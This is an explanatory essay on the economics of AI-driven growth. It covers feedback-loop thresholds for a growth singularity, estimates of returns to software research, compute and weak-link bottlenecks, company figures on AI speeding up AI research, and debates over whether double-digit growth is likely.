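AI does some of the tasks in each kind of research and in producing goods and services. More AI labour in software or chip research improves software or chips. In general research or goods production, it raises output, which pays for more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the threshold in terms of money: growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually generates more than a dollar of output.

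### Adding up the loops

Let f_S be the automated share of software research. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, software research rises by f_S percent. Davidson and colleagues set 1 − φ, the strength of diminishing returns to ideas, at 1 for software. If λ is also 1, software can become f_S percent more efficient before its growth rate falls back to its original level, so AI labour rises by another f_S percent.

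For chips, they use the value of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found. If f_H is the automated share of chip research, 1 percent more AI labour makes chips f_H/0.2 = 5f_H percent better.

The other two loops work by raising output. For general technology, 1 − φ is 3.1, so an automated share f_A improves technology by f_A/3.1 percent. Workers receive 60 percent of income and owners of capital the rest. Because capital grows along with output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6 percent, or about 1.7 percent. In goods production, if AI does a share f_Y of the workers' tasks, output rises by 0.6f_Y percent at first and by f_Y percent once capital has caught up. Chip purchases then rise in proportion to output.

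A finite-time singularity occurs if these four effects add up to more than 1:

f_S/1 + f_H/0.2 + f_A/(3.1 × 0.6) + f_Y > 1

If AI does the same share f of the tasks in several sectors, the thresholds are as follows.

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum of the loops | Share needed for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
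| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100% is exactly at the threshold |

These shares count only tasks that AI takes over from today's workers. Tasks that machines already do are part of capital's 40 percent.

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the sum when all sectors are equally automated. Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. Under the weights above, it has five times the effect of automating a task in goods production and nine times the effect of automating one in general research.

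Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. They warn that the low thresholds assume that tasks done by AI can substitute fairly well for those only people can do, which they consider too optimistic.

The four loops can simply be added here because they all pass through AI labour. If fields also help each other directly, a matrix replaces the sum. Each number in the matrix gives the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in one field improves another. Suppose that 1 percent better software makes chips 2 percent better, that 1 percent better chips make software 0.6 percent better, and that neither field helps itself. Neither field could accelerate alone, but an improvement in software now leads, through better chips, to a further software improvement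 1.2 times as large. That takes two steps, so the factor per step is about 1.1, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With more fields, the proportions between the improvements usually stop changing after many steps. The improvements then all grow at each step by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if that factor is above 1.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The feedback loops add up to 1.33, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It doesn't estimate when AI will be able to do all software research, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

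Software alone would not produce this result. If 1 − φ = 1, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but also makes the next percentage improvement twice as hard. These effects cancel, so the growth rate of software depends only on the number and quality of chips. It stays constant if they do, and doubles if total computing capacity doubles.

The timing therefore depends heavily on how fast companies add chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. Another six years at that pace would multiply capacity by about 1,250. The research equation implies that fully automated software research would then improve software about 1,250 times as fast as at the start. But companies have expanded capacity this quickly by sharply increasing their spending on chips, and that spending can't keep growing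 much faster than the economy.

### How much research better software requires

Economists who study AI often describe diminishing returns with the ratio r = λ/(1−φ), called the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling the total research done so far makes software four times as efficient. When AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed, software progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the calibration above, r is exactly 1.

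When progress is fairly steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates this ratio for recent language models. Its main evidence on efficiency is the price of using freely downloadable models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of how quickly training became more efficient, and concludes that software efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithms of the two factors gives an r of 1.07.

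The table compares this result with others that Tadepalli collects: one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden; one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho; and two by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| | Kind of software | Best estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
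| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. The six-year simulation requires less from software, because the 5 percent automation in other sectors contributes 0.33 to the sum, leaving 0.67. All five best estimates are above 0.67, but three of the ranges extend below it.

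The ranges are wide partly because research effort is hard to measure. Counts of published papers leave out work that companies keep secret, and staff numbers at AI companies leave out university researchers whose ideas the companies use. If the number of outside researchers has grown more slowly than company staff, total research effort has grown less than Tadepalli assumes and r is higher. The staff figures also start in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

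A value of r above 1 is enough only if AI can do all the research. If some tasks always remain with people, Tadepalli finds that the share of those tasks must shrink fast enough. The evidence for how fast it shrinks comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50 percent of the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

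Tadepalli estimates that automation would be more than fast enough, scoring 3.45 on a scale where 1 is the minimum, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli cautions that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of runaway progress. Knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

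Using a task's length to measure its difficulty also weakens the estimate for automation. Choosing a research direction may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming.

### Chip research or chip factories?

The thresholds that include chips depend most on the value of 0.2. Bloom and colleagues compared progress in chips only with research spending, but chip makers also had to build new factories, with more expensive equipment, for each generation of chips. If that investment caused some of the progress, research alone achieved less than the figure implies, and AI researchers would also achieve less than it implies without new factories.

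If, for example, research accounts for half of the growth in transistor numbers and investment for the other half, then 1 − φ is 0.4, and AI must do 40 percent of chip research instead of 20 percent to cross the threshold by that route alone. The choice of companies matters about as much. Counting only Intel's research puts 1 − φ at roughly 0.4, and the patent-weighted measure puts it at 0.14.

The table shows how the thresholds change with the returns to software research and with diminishing returns to chip research.

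| | All sectors | Software and chip research | Chip research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 17% | 20% | exactly at 100% |
| Software r = 0.83 | 14% | 17% | 20% | never |
| Software r = 1.89 | 12% | 15% | 20% | 53% |
| Chips 1 − φ = 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% | exactly at 100% |
| Chips 1 − φ = 1 | 28% | 50% | exactly at 100% | exactly at 100% |
| Chips 1 − φ = 3.1 | 35% | 76% | never | exactly at 100% |

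The returns to software research determine whether software can accelerate by itself, but they hardly affect the share of tasks that must be automated across all sectors for growth to accelerate. The returns to chip research matter mainly for that threshold. Even if chip research faced the same diminishing returns as general technology, which seems very pessimistic given its record, automating 35 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough.

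The chip figure also calls for caution because the number of transistors on a chip is only a rough guide to how much AI work it can do for a given price, which is what matters for the feedback loop. The figure also measures past progress, over decades in which chip makers made transistors steadily smaller. If there is much less room to shrink them further, AI researchers would face stronger diminishing returns than their human predecessors did.

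### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. A larger team could perhaps manage with less of it by designing experiments more carefully or finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones. But if new ideas always require large experiments, a shortage of chips would soon hold back a rapidly growing number of AI researchers.

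Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, computing power eventually limits how much research gets done. Software progress could then accelerate only if φ were above 1, as with a fixed number of human researchers.

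If the elasticity is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but less than if they could fully replace experiments. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research and researchers have one third, r would have to be above 3. None of the best estimates in the earlier table is that high.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This strong response led to an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that one input can easily replace the other.

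However, leading models also grew much larger, so testing an idea at close to full size took more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a rising share of their money on experiments. The estimated elasticity was about zero, which means that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

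The data are too poor to decide between these results. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

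Tom Davidson's Forethought essay, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quotes researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between inputs to AI research, but argued that inputs in other parts of the economy often can't easily replace each other.

Even with an elasticity below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the limit. Davidson's essay gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers makes software improve about 30 times as fast. The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity, though. If researchers and computing power start with equal weight, progress can become at most four times as fast with an elasticity of 0.67, and at most twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

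A shortage of computing power is a stronger objection to acceleration through software alone than to the full model of linked loops, where more and better chips can run more experiments. The matrix method gives the share of tasks that AI must do in each of the other sectors for a singularity, assuming that this share is the same in each, that AI does all software research, and that r is 1.

| What limits software research | Share of other sectors' tasks AI must do |
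|---|---|
| Only the number of AI researchers | any share above zero |
| Researchers and computing power, with an elasticity of 1 and two thirds of the weight on computing power | 6% |
| Total computing power for experiments | 8% |
| The number of full-size experiments, if models grow as fast as computing power | 15% |

With 5 percent automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches the threshold only in the first row. In the next two rows, a few more percentage points of automation would be enough. In the last row, software contributes nothing to the acceleration, so the other three loops must reach the threshold without it.

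Growth in computing power also affects the estimates of r. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model and compares software progress with growth in staff alone. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research effort, and research computing has also doubled every seven months, then research effort has grown faster than staff numbers and the estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.85. With a fixed number of chips, only the researchers' input can grow. It has the remaining third of the weight, so the effective value of r is 0.28.

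One episode at OpenAI is some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to training and testing them fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers increased their use of other models enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. But a company that has bought expensive chips has good reason to keep them busy, even with experiments of little value.

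### How much AI already speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures in 2026 on their own use of AI. In mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

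Running time measures how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown greatly since 2025, so the increase cannot be credited to agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

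Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast, the engineer finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Human review of the new code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

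Anthropic also asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even if AI has quadrupled the effective amount of research labour, software would not improve four times as fast. If computing power is unchanged, and labour and computing power start with equal weight, progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast with Whitfill and Wu's first elasticity and hardly speeds up with their second.

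Tests with a fixed goal show larger gains. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models.

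In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring system. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

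Research judgement is the hardest part to measure. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. In 64 percent of these cases, a second Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's. But in 127 other cases where the person's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

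Outside research, AI still falls short on some ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These figures describe work that goes into AI research, but the growth models depend on how much faster AI improves as a result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's attempt to measure this with a general index of AI capability. Anthropic found that its models' scores began to rise 1.86 times as fast if the change started with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it started with Opus 4.6. One model, Mythos Preview, accounts for much of the increase, and a larger training run could have produced the same jump without automated research.

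Even a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, so a faster pace does not prove that acceleration is self-sustaining. In a note on the economics of self-improving AI, METR (2026) identifies the effect of more capable AI on the speed of software progress as the most uncertain part of the feedback. METR could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because it found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop one.

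The companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Anthropic has divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. This comes close to measuring the automated share of the work, which is needed to apply the threshold. But as Tadepalli notes, the company has published only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check which tasks people still do or how quickly the share of those tasks is shrinking.

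## Bottlenecks, delays and physical limits

The low thresholds for automated AI research assume that additional work by AI can compensate fairly well for a shortage of work that only people can do. If it can't, the economy has a bottleneck, meaning a slowly improving task that output depends on and that other tasks cannot easily replace. Bottlenecks can hold growth down for decades even if AI improves very quickly.

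### Two tasks that need each other

Suppose an economy produces only houses, which take design and construction, and spends equal amounts on the two. The benefit of better design depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon). If design becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to construction, builders use about ε percent more design for each unit of construction. The number of houses is

houses = (½·D^((ε−1)/ε) + ½·C^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

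where D and C are the amounts of design and construction. Both start at 1, and the table shows what happens if only design increases.

| Amount of design | Houses if ε is close to 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| infinite | 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |

Doubling the amount of one task raises output almost as much when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 as when it is 2. The difference becomes clear when one task increases much more than the other. With an elasticity below 1, even an infinite amount of design work produces a finite number of houses, because the amount of construction work is still limited.

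The elasticity also determines how spending is divided. If it is 0.5 and design becomes a hundred times cheaper, builders use only ten times as much design per unit of construction, so they spend a tenth as much on design as on construction. A task that machines do very well can therefore become a small part of the economy.

### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending, and machines suddenly do these tasks without limit. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

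(1 / (1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer. This result corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The table shows how many times larger output would be at other elasticities and for larger groups of tasks.

| Share of spending (s) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
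|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's published article. If cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, output would rise by only 19 percent. The formula gives this result when the elasticity is 0.2.

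These examples leave out what the replaced workers do next. In the housing economy with an elasticity of 0.5, free design doubles the number of houses. But if half the workforce had been designers, and they could all learn to build as well as the existing builders, the number of builders would double and the number of houses would quadruple. Moving workers to other jobs hardly matters when only software is automated, because software employs few people, but it could matter a great deal if all cognitive labour were automated, although retraining takes time.

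The idea that a process is only as good as its worst step comes largely from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones calls these worst steps weak links. His favourite example is computing. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

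Reasonable evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the capital-labour estimates also include firms giving machines tasks that people used to do.

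William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested for signs of an approaching singularity. If information technology could easily replace other inputs, its share of spending would grow as it got cheaper, capital's share of income would grow, and productivity growth would speed up. Capital's share had risen, but most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

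Newer figures are still mixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. But the share going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Both series mostly cover the period before AI agents. The tests can also detect a change only after it has spread through much of the economy, so a negative result is better evidence about the present than about the next fifteen years.

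### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti begin with history. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people. This gives

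productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with any other source of productivity. In American private business since 1950, productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was about −0.1 percent and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth, even if machines had improved at their old tasks as fast as they did.

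These numbers depend on how quickly machines took over tasks. To measure this, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. They call this measurement "heroic" and check what happens if the true pace was half as fast.

| | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Machines' lead over people (percentage points a year) | Lead if automation was half as fast |
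|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 |

The headline finding, a lead of at least 3 points in every industry, fails this check. Machines plausibly improve faster than people, but the estimated size of the gap depends on an AI model's assessment of industrial history.

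### Growth that accelerates slowly

When they model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback from output to research and let better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They use the American estimate of φ, −2, and consider three long-run possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

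One set of simulations continues the historical pattern. In the newest figures, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.3, then 2.6 and then 3 percent. The March version of the paper has slightly lower figures, with growth reaching 2.5 percent in 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than without any acceleration. The three possibilities do not visibly differ over the next 75 years.

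The other set, "Moore's Law everywhere", assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.7 percent and rises to 7.3 percent and then 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the 13 percent growth in 2040. In the March version, growth was 9.6 percent by 2040, and income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. The highest income marked on the graph rose from 7.4 to 23.5 times the old trend between the two versions.

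A model with many bottlenecks can still produce double-digit growth within fifteen years if it assumes "Moore's Law everywhere", but that assumption is extreme. It requires machines for nursing and plumbing to immediately start improving as fast as computers did, and under it, simulated growth starts at more than twice the actual American rate.

The long-run results of the historical version are also fragile. When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, the strength of the feedback is a single number, Φ, and growth reaches a finite-time singularity if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

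Φ·n / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. In the March version Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, so growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, after a very long transition. With Φ at 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and with Φ at 0.98 it would be 49 percent. The data can't distinguish between these values. The slow growth of the next few decades is a much sturdier result, provided that automation keeps its historical pace.

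### How fast automation would have to be

The same model can also show what pace of automation would overcome the bottlenecks. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do. If people are equally good at all of these tasks and can move between them, the most that each person's work can support is proportional to

(1/h)^(1/(1−ε))

When the share of tasks that still need human workers (h) halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles the ceiling on output. The ceiling rises further because fewer tasks hold output back. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, each halving of h multiplies the ceiling by 2.4.

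In Jones and Tonetti's data, the human share of tasks in private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, halving about every 40 years. The table shows how quickly the ceiling on output per person rises at this pace and at faster ones.

| Human share of tasks halves every | Growth of the ceiling per year, with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.2% |
| 10 years | 9% |
| 5 years | 19% |
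| 3 years | 33% |
| 2 years | 54% |

For explosive growth, the share of tasks done by humans would have to halve about every 3.3 years. That pace is necessary but not sufficient, because the economy would also need enough machines to do the other tasks. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. The pace might be far higher in AI research, where the human share more than halves every 131 days by Tadepalli's rough estimate. The human share has not fallen nearly that fast in the rest of the economy.

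Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, thinks Jones's slow results come almost entirely from the low elasticity. By this calculation, the pace of automation matters more. Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the ceiling grow about a seventh faster, while doubling the pace of automation makes it grow twice as fast. But Bayesian Investor's main argument is also about pace. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, leaving bottlenecks such as energy. His support for this comes mainly from extending the trend in computer-based tasks to physical ones. That is a large step, because success at programming is only indirect evidence that robots will soon manage physical jobs such as rewiring an old house.

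Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding production back. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns, which supports Coey's point.

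Coey also questions whether parameters fitted to the last forty years or more will stay the same. AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. The model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. In the model, either people or machines do each task, but in practice AI might ease a bottleneck by making the person doing the task more productive.

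Most of these changes would speed up automation, and the slow results depend heavily on its assumed pace. Coey's proposal to add "digital workers" might change less than it seems, because AI that replaces people already counts as capital in the model. An AI system that could learn many tasks at once would matter, because progress on one task would carry over to all the others. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

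The disagreement about how many tasks AI must take over is also partly about speed. Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. But in a simulation model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and explosive growth requires automating about 50 to 70 percent.

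By the formula above, automating 30 percent of the tasks that people now do would raise the ceiling by 56 percent if the elasticity is 0.2. That is 4.6 percent a year if the automation takes ten years, or 25 percent a year if it takes two. A high growth rate at 30 percent automation is therefore compatible with bottlenecks if automation is very quick, but it lasts only while the share of automated tasks keeps rising.

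### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they are very optimistic about AI's abilities and accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. They think a more reasonable baseline is 4 to 5 percent a year, which would still be far above the recent norm.

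They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that expands tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. They expect that most people would find even a doubling impressive.

This is a useful check on claims of sustained fast growth, but a much weaker one on claims of a late acceleration. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year for twelve years and then by 15 percent a year for three, it ends up at 1.93 times its starting level. Someone who expects incomes to double by 2041 could therefore still expect double-digit growth in the last few years before then.

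Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

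The second assumption matters because of how statisticians measure growth. Growth in real output is roughly a spending-weighted average of the growth rates of different goods. If automated goods grow by 50 percent a year but make up a tenth of spending, they add 5 percentage points. If everything else grew by 2 percent, automated goods would have to make up a sixth of spending for total output to grow by 10 percent. With an elasticity below 1, falling prices push that share down, as happened with computers. Automating more kinds of goods keeps it up.

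Some economists see a further problem in demand. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues that almost all economic studies of AI examine how it raises productivity and few examine what people would want the extra output for. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a mechanism in which large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, which leaves a smaller consumer market. Companies that develop AI may then earn too little to justify more innovation.

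Investment is also demand and counts towards output, so firms that sell chips, robots and power stations to each other could grow quickly for years with little consumption, as long as their owners expected to profit eventually. Weak consumer demand would end this growth sooner if the owners were counting on consumers to buy more in the near future.

The list is also too strict, because double-digit growth does not need all five assumptions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, cheap enough machine workers produce 30 percent growth through investment alone, without any technological progress. Growth could also be fast despite some cyberattacks, if the losses were small compared with the gains.

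The first assumption is much harder to do without. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after their early successes in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency. A machine that can do most of a job may be worth little until it can do the rest. The best reply is that general AI might learn the remaining parts of many jobs at around the same time, without two decades of separate engineering for each. If that happens, past technologies are a poor guide to the pace of automation. So far the evidence for this is much stronger in software than in physical work, so Moll and Imas's baseline seems more likely than double-digit growth by 2041. But their arguments don't justify calling such growth "extremely unlikely", since even Jones's model reaches 13 percent under one of its assumptions.

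Moll has bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American output per person rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They have staked $240,000 between them against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. The opponents need only a 20 percent chance of winning to break even, so they could accept the bet even if they thought such growth was unlikely.

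### Steps that take time

In equations of continuous growth, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, designing, training and testing a new AI system takes time, which delays its contribution to its successor. Li and colleagues found that any fixed delay replaces the singularity, where growth reaches infinity in finite time, with double-exponential growth, which is very fast but always finite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what happens if the delays get shorter.

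He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an infinite amount.

Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many steps happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total improvement by that date is finite. If infinitely many steps fit into a finite time but their improvements have a finite total, capability never passes that total. When both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the date by which all the steps are complete.

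A model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, meets both conditions. Computers double in speed after two years, and because they also do the research, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years. In the table below, the first step always takes one year, and later steps get shorter according to different rules.

| Length of step n | Time for 10 steps | Time for 1,000 steps | Time for a million steps | Time for infinitely many steps |
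|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | a million years | infinite |
| 1/n years | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | infinite |
| 1/n^1.01 years | 2.9 years | 7.3 years | 13.5 years | 101 years |
| Half the previous step | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

The second and third rules are almost indistinguishable even after a million steps, when each step takes about half a minute or less, but only the third leads to a singularity. As Ord points out, larger improvements can't make up for steps that shorten too slowly, so under the second rule capability stays finite on every date even if the improvements grow faster than any exponential. Adding one unit of capability at each step is enough for capability to become infinite in a finite time under the third rule.

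Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of AI research. Better methods for training a model take months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Once generation times can't get any shorter, a process that improves by a constant percentage each generation grows exponentially. He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might begin with growth at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over, continue exponentially at the speed of machines, and finally level off.

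A minimum time step prevents output from becoming infinite in finite time, but the exponential phase could still be extremely fast. To grow by 30 percent a year, output must rise by 2.2 percent per step if steps last a month, by 30 percent if they last a year, and 3.7-fold if they last five years. Monthly steps would therefore not prevent explosive growth, but five-year steps, which are more realistic for factories and power stations, would be a serious obstacle unless each round of construction were several times as large as the last.

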